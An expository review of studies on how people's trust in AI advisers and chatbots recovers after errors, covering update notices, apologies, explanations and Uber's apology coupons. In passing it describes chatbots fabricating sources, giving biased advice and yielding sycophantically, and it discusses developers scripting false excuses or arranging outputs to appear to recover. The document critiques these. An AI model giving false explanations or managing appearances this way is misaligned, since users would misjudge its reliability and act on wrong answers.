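A believer and a sceptic start 48 percentage points apart in the accuracy they expect from the AI, and after ten answers they are 7 apart. By this calculation, an update notice should affect trust a great deal for the first few answers and very little after ten. Pareek and colleagues measured trust after all ten and found that the notice still had a large effect. Part of that effect may therefore have had little to do with expected accuracy. For example, people may have found the AI more honest.

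Pareek and colleagues recorded whether people accepted each answer, but they don't report acceptance rates for each message, so it is unknown whether people who heard about the update accepted more right answers, more wrong ones or both.

The AI also improved regardless of which message it gave, so the update notice was always followed by the improvement it implied. A harder test would keep the AI at 20% after the notice for some participants and count how many wrong answers they accept before they stop believing it.

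Later papers have blurred the difference between announcing an update and making one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites the experiment as evidence that "minimal transparency" can aid trust repair, though a notice about an update that never happened isn't transparent. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) describe model updates as "showing the system has actually improved", apparently referring to the same result.

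Sen and Lee's experiment kept the error the same and varied who corrected it. A chatbot called Drew chatted with 120 people about their lives and then told them a common but false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in it about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.76 when the web page did and 4.79 when the expert chatbot did. Ratings of Drew's expertise differed by a similar amount.

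Some of this difference is reasonable, since a chatbot that finds its own mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't. However, a single correction planned by the researchers is weak evidence of that ability. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because it lacked a group that saw no error and a group that saw the error go uncorrected.

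### Recovery through later answers

An AI can also regain trust by being right, without announcing anything. *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025) reports an experiment at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. In it, 68 people saw a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, and the third answer contained an error. Each participant had one of three kinds of help: the model's confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and have some control. Trust dropped right after the error and then recovered, quickly at first and then more slowly. The recovery was the same with all three kinds of help.

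Every participant received one of the three, so the study had no untreated group. All three may have helped equally, or none may have helped. With about 23 people in each group, a simple comparison of averages would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.8 standard deviations. The announced update's advantage over silence was about 0.7, so even an effect of that size could have gone undetected.

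Martell and colleagues found that trust in the model recovered far more slowly than ratings of how reliable each answer was. It should, because a correct answer to the fourth question deserves a high rating at once, but the model has still got only three out of four right. If all the later answers are correct, its record rises to 80% after five questions, 90% after ten and 95% after 20. The record improves quickly at first and then more slowly, much as trust did. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may do irrevocable damage, and participants did express lasting distrust, but a recovery that slows down over 20 questions doesn't show that the damage is permanent.

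Errors can do more harm when the AI expresses high confidence. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people an AI's answers to 60 invented questions, each with the AI's stated confidence. Participants decided whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their decision and then learned the outcome. In one group, the AI's confidence was higher when it was right than when it was wrong, with a small overlap. In another, the AI followed this pattern for ten questions, gave five wrong answers with at least 70% confidence, and then returned to the earlier pattern for the remaining 45.

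The five confident errors lowered the average bet from about 7 cents to 5. People also became worse at judging when the AI was right, deciding correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% without the errors. They earned 4.0 cents a question after the errors, compared with 5.2 without them. Five right answers given with low confidence reduced trust less, but people still earned only 4.2 cents a question.

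In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors. People who had seen nine of them decided correctly on 72% of the questions that followed, up to the 40th, and on 84% after that. Their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents. People who saw none decided correctly 92% of the time and bet nearly 7 cents. The first group had regained much of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones but were still reluctant to bet on it.

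Some of their caution was reasonable, because they couldn't know that the run of confident errors wouldn't return. But the evidence for it weakened as they saw more answers. For someone who saw five confident errors, those errors were a third of the first 15 answers but only a twelfth of all 60.

Outside the laboratory, people's responses to such errors vary widely. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about facts that language models invent, 49% of participants said their experiences had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor fall and 31% a significant one. Some of those who lost the most trust had not known that models invent facts until the survey showed them an example, so they had probably trusted the models too much. About 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation, for example according to whether they faced an important decision.

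The order of right and wrong answers can affect trust too. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people an AI's verdicts on 14 images in either a military security or a social media moderation task. The AI either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Trust depended on the timing and severity of the mistake as well as on the AI's accuracy.

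The position of a system's one mistake shouldn't matter if its accuracy is stable, but recent answers should count for more if its accuracy may be changing, so reacting more strongly to a late mistake isn't always a bias. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this tendency by arranging a system's outputs so that an interaction ends well. For example, an assistant that followed every error with a few easy answers would seem to recover without becoming more reliable.

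### Good behaviour with and without a lie

Earlier deception also affects how much trust later behaviour restores. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow studied this in *Promises and lies* (2006), using a game in which 262 participants believed they were playing with another person. In each of seven rounds, participants could keep $6 or pass it to their partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The researchers controlled the partner's decisions, giving back nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants learned the partner's decision even when they had kept their money.

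Half of the participants received false assurances before the first two rounds, such as "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you". Before the third round, the partner sent an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, both, or neither.

When the partner had not lied, good behaviour alone was enough to restore trust. The researchers' model predicts that about 89% of participants pass in the long run, with or without a promise. The promise only made people pass sooner, raising the probability of passing by 58 percentage points in the third round, 35 in the fourth, 15 in the fifth and 7 in the sixth. The apology had no significant effect on recovery. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that the job candidate in Kim and colleagues' experiment had also said it would not happen again, so the benefit of her apology may have come partly from that promise.

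The same good behaviour restored much less trust after the lies. The model estimates long-run passing at 52%, and the promise raised passing in the third round by only about 7 points. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers", but they are extrapolating from a few rounds of good behaviour.

Participants faced the same choice as the people who had to decide between 80% and 60%. Passing $6 to get $9 back makes money on average if the chance of getting the $9 is above two thirds. Before the final round, the partner had returned $9 in four rounds out of six, which is exactly two thirds. Participants who had started passing before then were presumably treating the partner as someone who had changed, rather than giving all the rounds equal weight. They were right, and people who had been lied to earned less because they held back. Still, their caution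 was not foolish, because a partner who has lied twice might behave well only until there is more to gain.

In a final survey, people who had not been lied to rated the partner 4.77 out of 7 if they had received a promise and 3.48 if they had received no message. The difference was reasonable because, although both groups had seen the same payments, only the first had seen the partner keep a promise, even in the last round, when cooperation could bring no further reward.

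Announcing an update is like making this promise if the system then improves, but like giving the false assurances if it doesn't. Pareek and colleagues did not test how trust would change if people found out there had been no update. Participants in Schweitzer and colleagues' study also saw good behaviour whether or not they took part, whereas someone who has stopped using an assistant doesn't see its later answers.

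### When the model really changes

Real updates can make a system worse, at least for some tasks, and users may not notice. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting an AI after an update had reduced its performance. It adds that users often assume an update is an improvement. An update notice may therefore raise trust even when the update doesn't improve the system.

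This isn't always true of large public releases. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) uses 668,000 Reddit posts about AI systems, from October 2022 to December 2025, to compare the mood before and after new models appeared. The table gives the percentage-point change in the shares of positive and negative posts.

| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts |
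|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | −8.1 | +16.0 |

After GPT-5 was released, users complained about losing the earlier model GPT-4o, about worse performance and about broken routines for writing and coding. Complaints about removed features and reliability became less common after GPT-5.1 was released, a change Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe as "more about de-escalation than enthusiasm". Their data can't separate the effect of the new model from other changes at OpenAI or from the passing of time.

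These are shifts in sentiment, which is a poor guide to whether trust matches accuracy. Much of the anger at DeepSeek R1 came from people who couldn't reach the overloaded service, and much of the enthusiasm for Claude 4 came from the wider release of its coding tool, Claude Code. The people posting also changed. The R1 comparison had 119 posts from before the release and 2,253 from after it. The share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the models became far more capable.

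Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined the reaction to GPT-5 in about 1,500 posts on X. Users described learning GPT-4o's quirks, developing ways to prompt it and building their work around its outputs. Many then found GPT-5 less creative, less nuanced and unreliable for complex professional tasks. Some also mourned GPT-4o as a companion. The posts come from a protest campaign, so they don't show how common these experiences were or whether GPT-5 made more mistakes on such tasks.

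They do suggest that even a successful update can leave a user worse off. The discerning user in the earlier example handled 92 answers out of 100 correctly with an assistant that was right 80 times, because she had a good sense of when it was wrong. Suppose an update raises its accuracy to 90%, but the remaining mistakes come in places she doesn't expect. If she now accepts every answer, she handles 90 correctly, two fewer than before, even though the assistant is right ten more times. She would be right to complain that she can't rely on it as she used to.

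The same update would help a user who had accepted all of the old assistant's answers, because she would go from 80 correct answers to 90. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend that companies, where they can, keep established models available during a transition. The discerning user could then ask both models questions whose answers she can check, and learn where the new one fails before she has to depend on it.

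## Apologies and explanations from AI advisers and chatbots

A chatbot can apologise for an error or explain it within seconds, though its developer may need weeks to correct the model. Research on how users respond to these apologies and explanations grew partly out of an older finding that people often abandon an algorithm after an error they would forgive in a person.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives this tendency its name and illustrates it with a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. If she made the decision herself, she will probably shrug off the delay. If her satnav made it, she may be reluctant to use the satnav in a similar situation again.

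They ran five studies with almost 2,400 people in all. In one, 361 participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well business school students would do, using data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the paid task, some participants saw the model's accuracy for 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. All participants then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for the next ten students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

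People who had watched the model make predictions were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies, so people who rejected it could expect to earn less.

The participants' lower confidence in the model may still have been accurate. A participant who expects eight of the model's ten predictions to earn a bonus, and then learns that about three will, should lower her expectations. She makes a mistake if she then chooses her own predictions, of which only two will earn one. Dietvorst and colleagues could identify this as undertrust because they knew which forecaster was better. Most experiments on trust repair have no such standard for judging whether trust is too low.

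People don't avoid algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that other researchers have cited the 2015 paper as if it were about how often people use algorithms, when it is about what happens after people see an algorithm err. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) gave 189 South Korean fund investors identical recommendations from either an AI system or human experts. The investors, who had seen no errors, trusted the AI slightly more than the experts (4.79 out of 7, against 4.44).

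In a second experiment by Han and Ko, with 294 investors, a bad recommendation sharply lowered trust. But the changes in trust from round to round did not differ significantly between AI and human advisers, so people don't always lose more trust when the error is an AI's. They may also be less upset by an AI's error than by a human's. In an experiment with 250 people, Qin, Zhou and Zhong (*Why human mistakes hurt more?*) found that human errors caused stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether mild or severe.

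Giving people some control can reduce algorithm aversion without any apology. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Small adjustments can't do much harm to an accurate forecast, so allowing them may be a good way to keep people using the better forecaster.

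### The same mistake by an AI and by a human expert

In two experiments published in *AI & Society*, Turel and Cui (2026) tested what happens when an adviser apologises for an error. Participants either estimated weights, which have correct answers, or scored attractiveness, which is a matter of taste. An AI or a human expert advised them accurately at first and then made a large error. The adviser then offered no apology, a simple apology, or an apology that also gave a cause. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI consulting, describes the results.

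Turel and Cui measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a participant moves from her own estimate toward the adviser's. If she thinks the answer is 70 kg, the adviser says 80 kg, and she settles on 77 kg, she has moved 7 of the 10 kg, so the weight is 0.7. After the error and apology, the average weight fell by 0.45 for the AI and by 0.34 for the human expert. If this participant reacted like the average one, she would now settle on 72.5 kg with the AI and 73.6 kg with the human. The human expert's loss of influence was about three quarters as large as the AI's.

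According to OwnYourAI, participants' stated confidence in the AI's advice did not fall significantly more than their stated confidence in the human's, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected their harsher treatment of the AI.

Neither fall is necessarily an overreaction. If a person's and an adviser's errors are unrelated, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight to give the advice is

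*p*² / (*p*² + *a*²),

where *p*² is the person's average squared error and *a*² is the adviser's. Someone who is usually off by 10 kg, with an adviser who is usually off by 5 kg, should give the advice a weight of 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. The table shows what happens to that weight if the adviser is then off by 20 kg.

| Good estimates before the large error | Adviser's average squared error | Best weight | Justified fall |
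|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212.5 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 118.8 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 62.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

With these invented numbers, a fall of 0.45 would be slightly too small after one good estimate and far too large after nine. But the fall should be the same for two advisers with the same record, so the extra 0.11 for the AI is justified only if participants had reason to think that software is more likely than an expert to repeat a large error.

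A simple apology from the AI did not significantly repair reliance or confidence. OwnYourAI adds that it can do harm. Since an apology without a reason gives no information about how accurate the next estimate will be, it could have helped only people who had overreacted to the error.

Reliance also fell more for weight estimates than for attractiveness ratings. That seems sensible, because a weight estimate that is 20 kg off is wrong, while an odd attractiveness rating may just reflect different taste.

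### Blaming the data

When participants were estimating weights, the AI's apology worked better if it gave a cause, and an outside cause restored more reliance than an admission of the AI's own limitations. The admission was that the tool did not yet support certain features of the image, which implied that it would improve. The outside cause was that the information fed into the AI had not included similar images. Blaming an outside cause also helped the AI more than it helped the human expert, in both reliance and confidence.

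OwnYourAI suggests that users assume an AI's competence is fixed. If so, an AI's admission of a weakness implies that the error will recur, while an outside cause may go away. *I Believe AI Can Learn from the Error. Or Can It Not?* (2023) supports this explanation. In its experiment, 150 people made 40 choices in a stock market game with recommendations from an AI. Trust recovered most among people who had been led to see an AI's abilities as fixed and then received an apology that blamed something outside the AI.

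How human the AI seems may also affect which apology works best. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021) used a similar game with 193 people. A machine-like agent repaired trust better when it blamed an outside cause, while a human-like agent did better when it blamed itself.

Other experiments suggest that accepting blame helps more generally. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, participants thought agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely were more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* cites two more studies with similar findings.

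Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers classify causes. Turel and Cui treat missing data as an outside cause. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a study of online health consultations, treats an AI that attributes its failure to inaccurate data as accepting responsibility. An AI learns what it knows from its data, so blaming the data is rather like blaming the military guide's weak sensor. Blaming another person is different because it adds an accusation. A finding that "outside blame" works in one experiment may therefore have little bearing on a finding that it fails in another.

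A better test of whether a stated cause will help calibration is whether it lets the user predict the next error. If the AI erred because its data lacked similar images, the user should be wary of unusual images but can rely on it for ordinary ones. An admission that the tool can't handle certain features would be equally useful if it named them. After either message, a user has good reason to rely more on the AI if the message is true and the AI can handle the next image.

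### When the excuse is false

Suppose an adviser has estimated the value of 20 pieces of furniture from photographs and got 16 right. Its developer has programmed it to blame all four errors on blurred photographs. If this explanation is true, and the user will send only sharp photographs from now on, she can disregard the four errors. The adviser's record on sharp photographs is then 16 out of 16, so she has little reason to doubt its next estimate.

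If the blur had nothing to do with the errors, she should still expect the adviser to be wrong about one time in five. If checking an estimate costs $5 and always catches an error, while acting on a wrong estimate costs $50, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 10%. If the excuse restores her trust and she stops checking, she loses an average of $10 per estimate instead of the $5 she would have paid to check it.

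A developer could also invent a new excuse for each error, and a user who believed them all would never lower her opinion of the adviser. Specific excuses offer some protection because they can turn out to be wrong. If the developer blames an error on a blurry photograph and the adviser then misjudges a table in a sharp one, the user learns that blur wasn't the whole problem. An excuse such as "unusual conditions" fits any error, so she can't test it.

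According to OwnYourAI, a deceitful apology may be permissible in some settings if it puts kindness and the relationship ahead of strict honesty. Its example is a navigation aid that keeps users calm when the stakes are high. This argument has some merit, because a panicking driver may do worse than one who follows an imperfect guide. But a driver who believes a false excuse is more likely to follow the guide's next wrong instruction, and high stakes make that instruction more dangerous.

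A language model can give an untrue explanation without anyone intending to deceive. The philosophical paper *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots produce apologies by echoing the kinds of things people say. A chatbot may explain an error in the same way, giving a plausible cause whether or not that cause is the real one.

### Which apologies people prefer

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked which apologies people would choose from a chatbot. They ran a preregistered study, meaning that they recorded their plan before collecting the data. The 162 participants read short exchanges in which a fictional user called Alice noticed one of three errors:

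- **Bias:** Alice liked solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. She asked whether it would have said the same to a boy.
- **Fabrication:** The chatbot recommended an article about mindfulness that did not exist.
- **Factual error:** The chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation because of a time zone difference.

Participants then chose between two apologies at a time. The rote version was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory version added a cause for the error, and the empathic version acknowledged the trouble it might cause Alice. Every version was followed by the same successful correction, after which Alice said it sounded right and thanked the chatbot.

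| Error | Order of preference | Statistically clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Fabrication | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |
| Factual error | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |

With all scenarios combined, people preferred explanatory apologies, and about half of those who chose one said they appreciated the explanation. Only about 7% said it taught them something they could use in later interactions. Among those who rejected an explanatory apology, 19% thought it contained unnecessary information and 12% thought it made excuses or shifted the blame.

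Participants accused the chatbot of making excuses particularly in the bias scenario, where it attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data. Some thought it was justifying a sexist answer. Turel and Cui's AI also blamed its data and benefited from doing so, but its error was a wrong weight, which is unlikely to insult anyone. After a biased answer, people wanted the chatbot to acknowledge the harm, and explaining the cause alone did not do that.

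The three explanations also differed in how much they could help Alice. After the reservation error, she learned that the chatbot had not accounted for the time zone, so she knows to check the time whenever she books across time zones. After the invented article, she learned that the chatbot generates answers from patterns in its training data "without real-time verification". This also applies to the replacement article it recommended in the next sentence. The replacement is real, but Alice couldn't know that without looking it up, as she had with the first. If she took the explanation seriously, she would check the replacement before thanking the chatbot. So a true explanation that people like can be a reason to trust the next answer less.

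Ashktorab and colleagues also asked participants how they would react to the errors themselves. People were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong reservation time than after the invented article or the biased advice. This is reasonable, because confusing two time zones is a narrow fault, while a chatbot that invents one source may invent others.

Participants who forgave a chatbot were not always willing to rely on it. One said they would not be angry about the invented article "because it's one mistake", but would probably not use the chatbot again in case it made another. If Esterwood is right that apologies restore trust by leading people to forgive, an apology would do little for this participant, who has already forgiven the chatbot and doubts only its accuracy.

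People who enjoy casual conversation with chatbots tended to favour empathic apologies, while those who like to understand and control how a chatbot behaves favoured explanatory ones. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that an assistant with a long memory could learn what each user prefers, though they warn that sycophancy could interfere. A person whose apology is rejected may ask why or push back, whereas a sycophantic chatbot may simply give in. A therapist who asks whether a patient thought he sounded harsh is also prepared to learn that he has misread the problem. Tailoring apologies to users' preferences is also risky because a user who finds explanations tedious may be the one who most needs to hear that the chatbot has not verified its sources.

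Some participants in a study by Ashktorab and colleagues thought an apology from a chatbot was irrelevant. When asked whether chatbots are responsible for what they do, 39% replied that chatbots are only programmed code, and 31% said the people who make or use them are responsible. The study draws on the work of the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists 12 features of a full apology, including that it comes from the responsible party and contains a commitment to reform. By that standard, the company behind a chatbot may be better placed to apologise than the chatbot, because the company can change the system.

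The participants who chose apologies for Alice were stating a preference, which is weak evidence of whether they would rely on an AI themselves. They saw an error that happened to somebody else, and they saw the correction succeed. AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who evaluate advice without acting on it, from people who must decide whether to follow it. By that distinction, these participants were bystanders.

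### Stated trust after a repair

Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, had 357 people use a customer service chatbot in a simulated online shop. The chatbot either misunderstood the customer or failed to understand her at all, and then tried one of four repairs. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, a notice from the researchers' university, illustrates them:

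| Repair | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Apology | "I apologize for my mistake. You're right." |
| Question | "Could you please point out where I made an error?" |
| Local explanation | A number beside each of several words, such as "Jeans: +0.78" and "Cap: −0.13" |
| Counterfactual options | Three alternatives that the customer can click |

A local explanation accounts for a single output. In the illustration, the numbers appear to show how much each word affected the chatbot's interpretation of the request. A customer who wanted a cap could see that "jeans" had counted for more than "cap".

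The apology, the local explanation and the counterfactual options raised stated trust compared with no repair, but the question did not. Konopka and Wiesche found no significant overall difference between the human-like repairs (apology and question) and the system-like ones (explanation and options). Repairs the chatbot carried out itself worked better than those that needed the customer's help.

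In the study of therapists' consensus described earlier, asking the patient about the problem was among the best first steps. Asking may have worked less well here because a patient knows something her therapist can't learn any other way, whereas a customer who has already stated her request has to do the chatbot's work. Although asking raised trust least of the repairs, it could still lead to good service by helping the chatbot get the order right.

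A later study by Konopka and Wiesche, with 261 participants, shows why it helps to measure behaviour as well as stated trust. TU Dortmund reports that human-like and system-like repairs again restored stated trust to a comparable degree, but that people who received system-like explanations were significantly more likely to keep using the chatbot. They may have understood the error better, or clicking on an alternative may have been quicker than retyping the request. Either could be a good reason to continue, but only if the chatbot handles the next request correctly.

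In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had participants build LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant based on a language model. Participants trusted the assistant significantly more when it actively communicated its mistakes than when it attempted no repair, and early repair tended to work better than late repair.

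In this kind of task, errors are easier to fix when the assistant admits them early, whatever the effect on trust. A builder who learns at step 5 that step 4 was wrong only has to remove a brick or two, but if she learns at step 12, she may have to take apart most of the car. The evacuation robot's apology, however, worked best just before people had to decide whether to follow the robot. An assistant might do well to admit an error immediately and mention it again when a similar step comes up.

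Klein and colleagues conclude that communicating failures is important for calibrating trust. An assistant that admits its errors gives people the information they need to do this. But a rise in trust doesn't show that they used that information, because trust would also rise if people took the admission as a sign that the remaining instructions were safe.

### An explanation that followed a financial loss

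Han and Ko's study shows recovery more clearly because they measured trust three times. In their second experiment, some of the 294 investors received good advice in both of the first two rounds, while others received a bad recommendation in the second and saw that their fund had lost money. Some of those who saw the loss then received an explanation, which covered the decline of the biotech sector, interest rates and the risk of concentrating investments, and included advice to diversify.

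Han and Ko report that the explanation helped trust recover and that trust ended above its starting level. The full set of averages makes this less impressive:

| Group | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 | +0.28 |
| Error without explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 | +0.18 |
| Error with explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 | +0.25 |

Trust rose in every group, and most in the group that saw no error. Those who heard an explanation finished only 0.02 points above those who did not. But Han and Ko found that trust rebounded significantly more between the second and third rounds in the group that heard an explanation. Since both groups started and finished at almost the same level, that group must have fallen further in the second round. Han and Ko report that people gave their second-round ratings before they heard the explanation, so it can't have caused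 the deeper fall. Part of the larger rebound may be regression to the mean.

It's also unclear how much trust should have fallen. A sensible investment can lose money in a bad year, so one loss is weak evidence against the adviser. If interest rates really caused the loss, that explanation was a good reason to discount it. But if the adviser had put too much of the client's money into biotech, mentioning concentration risk was closer to admitting a mistake.

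People with more financial knowledge lost more trust after the loss and regained more of it afterwards. Han and Ko describe this as more appropriate calibration. However, larger swings in trust are more accurate only if the adviser's reliability also changed that much, and the experiment did not measure that.

### Where the measures disagree

The results of these experiments depend heavily on what the researchers measured.

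| Measure | Apology alone | Explanation or stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Preference (Ashktorab and colleagues) | Rote apology ranked last after every error | Ranked first overall, but behind empathy after bias |
| Stated trust (Konopka and Wiesche) | Higher than with no repair | Higher than with no repair |
| Stated trust (Han and Ko) | Not tested | Almost the same final level as without it |
| Confidence in advice (Turel and Cui) | No significant repair | Adding a cause made no significant difference |
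| Weight of advice (Turel and Cui) | No significant repair | Better repair for weights, especially with an outside cause |
| Continued use (TU Dortmund) | Human-like repairs did worse | System-like explanations did better |

Stated trust and behaviour differ most clearly in two studies. In Konopka and Wiesche's, people reported similar trust in chatbots that used different repairs, but used some of them more than others. In Turel and Cui's, participants relied more on the AI when it gave a cause for its error, although their confidence in it did not recover significantly more. In both studies, explanations had more effect than the questionnaires showed.

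People's preferences among apologies are a poor guide to whether an apology will raise stated trust or change decisions. Participants in Alice's case clearly disliked the rote apology after the reservation error, yet a short apology was enough to raise stated trust in the online shop. The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but a developer who chose the most popular apology could not be sure it would change anyone's decisions.

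*AI apology* (2025), a review of studies from 2020 to 2023, found inconsistencies in the field and called for more attention to long-term outcomes. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study in which an apology with an explanation earned more trust and willingness to return than compensation alone, although compensation may satisfy people more at first. In the robot experiment described earlier, however, compensation did best. Meywirth, Janson and Söllner (2026), in *When Trust Breaks*, reviewed 62 studies and divided a trust violation and its repair into four stages, the last of which is "recalibrated trust". To know whether trust has reached that stage, researchers need to compare it with what the system can do.

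### What people do with the next wrong answer

Researchers who measure the weight of advice can still miss a bad repair if they report only an average. Suppose four in five of an adviser's estimates are good, and after an apology two users each give its advice an average weight of 0.5. One gives every estimate a weight of 0.5. The other gives good estimates 0.6 and bad ones 0.1. If a bad estimate is 40 kg away from both users' own estimates, the first user moves 20 kg towards it and the second moves 4 kg. An explanation that led the first user to weight advice as the second does would be very valuable, but the average would not change.

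The closest evidence on this point comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which explanations accompanied advice rather than following an error. The explanations did not help people override wrong advice, but this result is quite uncertain. People overrode 40% of wrong advice without explanations, and the 95% interval for the rate with explanations runs from about 32% to 44%, so explanations may have made people noticeably worse at rejecting wrong advice or slightly better. The result also does not show how people respond to an explanation of an error they have just caught, which may get more of their attention.

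Researchers could turn Ashktorab and colleagues' scenario into a direct test. Each participant would take Alice's place and discover that the chatbot had invented an article. The chatbot would then give a rote, empathic or explanatory apology, or none, and recommend ten more articles, two of them invented. The researchers would count how many real and how many invented articles each participant looked up before using them. If the warning about unverified answers works, people who received it should catch more of the invented articles, and they may well report trusting the chatbot less.

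## Whether a language model's apology predicts what it does next

When a chatbot apologises, the user has to decide whether anything besides its tone has changed. The apology is good evidence of a change only if chatbots apologise more often when they are about to improve than when they aren't. Economists have studied the same question about companies that let their customers down, and their answer depends mostly on how much an apology costs the company.

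### What a free apology can tell anyone

*Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) treats an apology as a way for one party to show another what kind of partner it is. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) applies this model to a firm and its customers. The customer doesn't know whether the firm is trustworthy, and even a trustworthy firm sometimes delivers a bad result, as when a taxi gets stuck in traffic. The firm then decides whether to apologise, and the customer stays or leaves for a competitor. The firm apologises only if the profit from customers who stay because of the apology is greater than the cost of the apology.

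Suppose that for every ten customers who receive an apology, one stays who would otherwise have left. A reliable firm earns $100 from each customer it keeps, because she stays for years, while an unreliable firm earns $30 before she discovers that it is unreliable. Each apology is therefore worth $10 on average to the reliable firm and $3 to the unreliable one. If an apology costs $5, only the reliable firm will apologise, so a customer who receives one can conclude that the firm is reliable. If it costs nothing, both firms will apologise, and she learns nothing from it.

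In a VoxEU column, Ho concludes that an apology with flowers is better the more expensive the flowers are, and that "It wasn't my fault" is perhaps the least effective apology because it is the easiest to say, unless the speaker has proof that would be hard to fake. Turel and Cui's participants, however, relied more on an AI after it blamed missing data without offering any proof. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) likewise note that strangers who are known to have broken someone's trust often win it back with promises and apologies that require no sacrifice. People may therefore believe such apologies more than the theory implies they should.

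### Late rides and $5 coupons

Halperin and colleagues tested the theory in 2017 on 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips had ended much later than the app had estimated, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. An hour after the trip, Uber sent each rider one of three apologies or no apology, with or without a $5 coupon. The basic apology was "Oh no! Your trip took longer than we estimated." In another, Uber admitted that its estimate was off, and in a third, the commitment apology, it added that it was working hard to give arrival times riders could count on. The researchers then tracked each rider's spending for 84 days.

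The table shows how spending changed compared with riders who received nothing. It counts only what riders paid themselves, after subtracting coupons.

| Message | First 7 days | First 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Commitment apology | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Coupon alone | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology with coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Commitment apology with coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

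Of these changes, only the two increases of 1.5% were statistically significant. Halperin and colleagues also pooled the three apologies sent without a coupon and found significantly lower spending by day 84. The coupon worked as well alone as with the basic apology, so riders seem to have responded to the money and not to the words. However, a coupon sent right after a late ride had a larger effect than the same coupon sent at a random time, which suggests that riders took it as a response to the delay.

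A second experiment on some of the riders tested repeated apologies. A first apology with a coupon raised spending by about 2% in the short term. Another after a second late ride made no significant difference, and another after a third made riders spend significantly less than if Uber had sent no new message. Halperin and colleagues attribute this to a broken promise, because an apology leads customers to expect the company to do better. Similarly, Nesset's robot lost trust when it promised to improve and then failed again.

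Riders received the coupons at random, so those with a coupon were using the same service as those without one, and their next trip was no more likely to arrive on time. A rider who took the coupon as a sign of more reliable service was mistaken, though she had no way of knowing it. By the standard of calibrated trust, even the apology that worked best commercially didn't make anyone's expectations more accurate.

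A language model's apology costs its developer almost nothing, so by this account it should give the user very little information. But the theory concerns firms that choose whether to apologise. A model's apologies and corrections might occur together simply because both follow when it has processed an objection and assessed it as sound. Researchers can measure whether they do occur together.

### Sorry, and the same answer again

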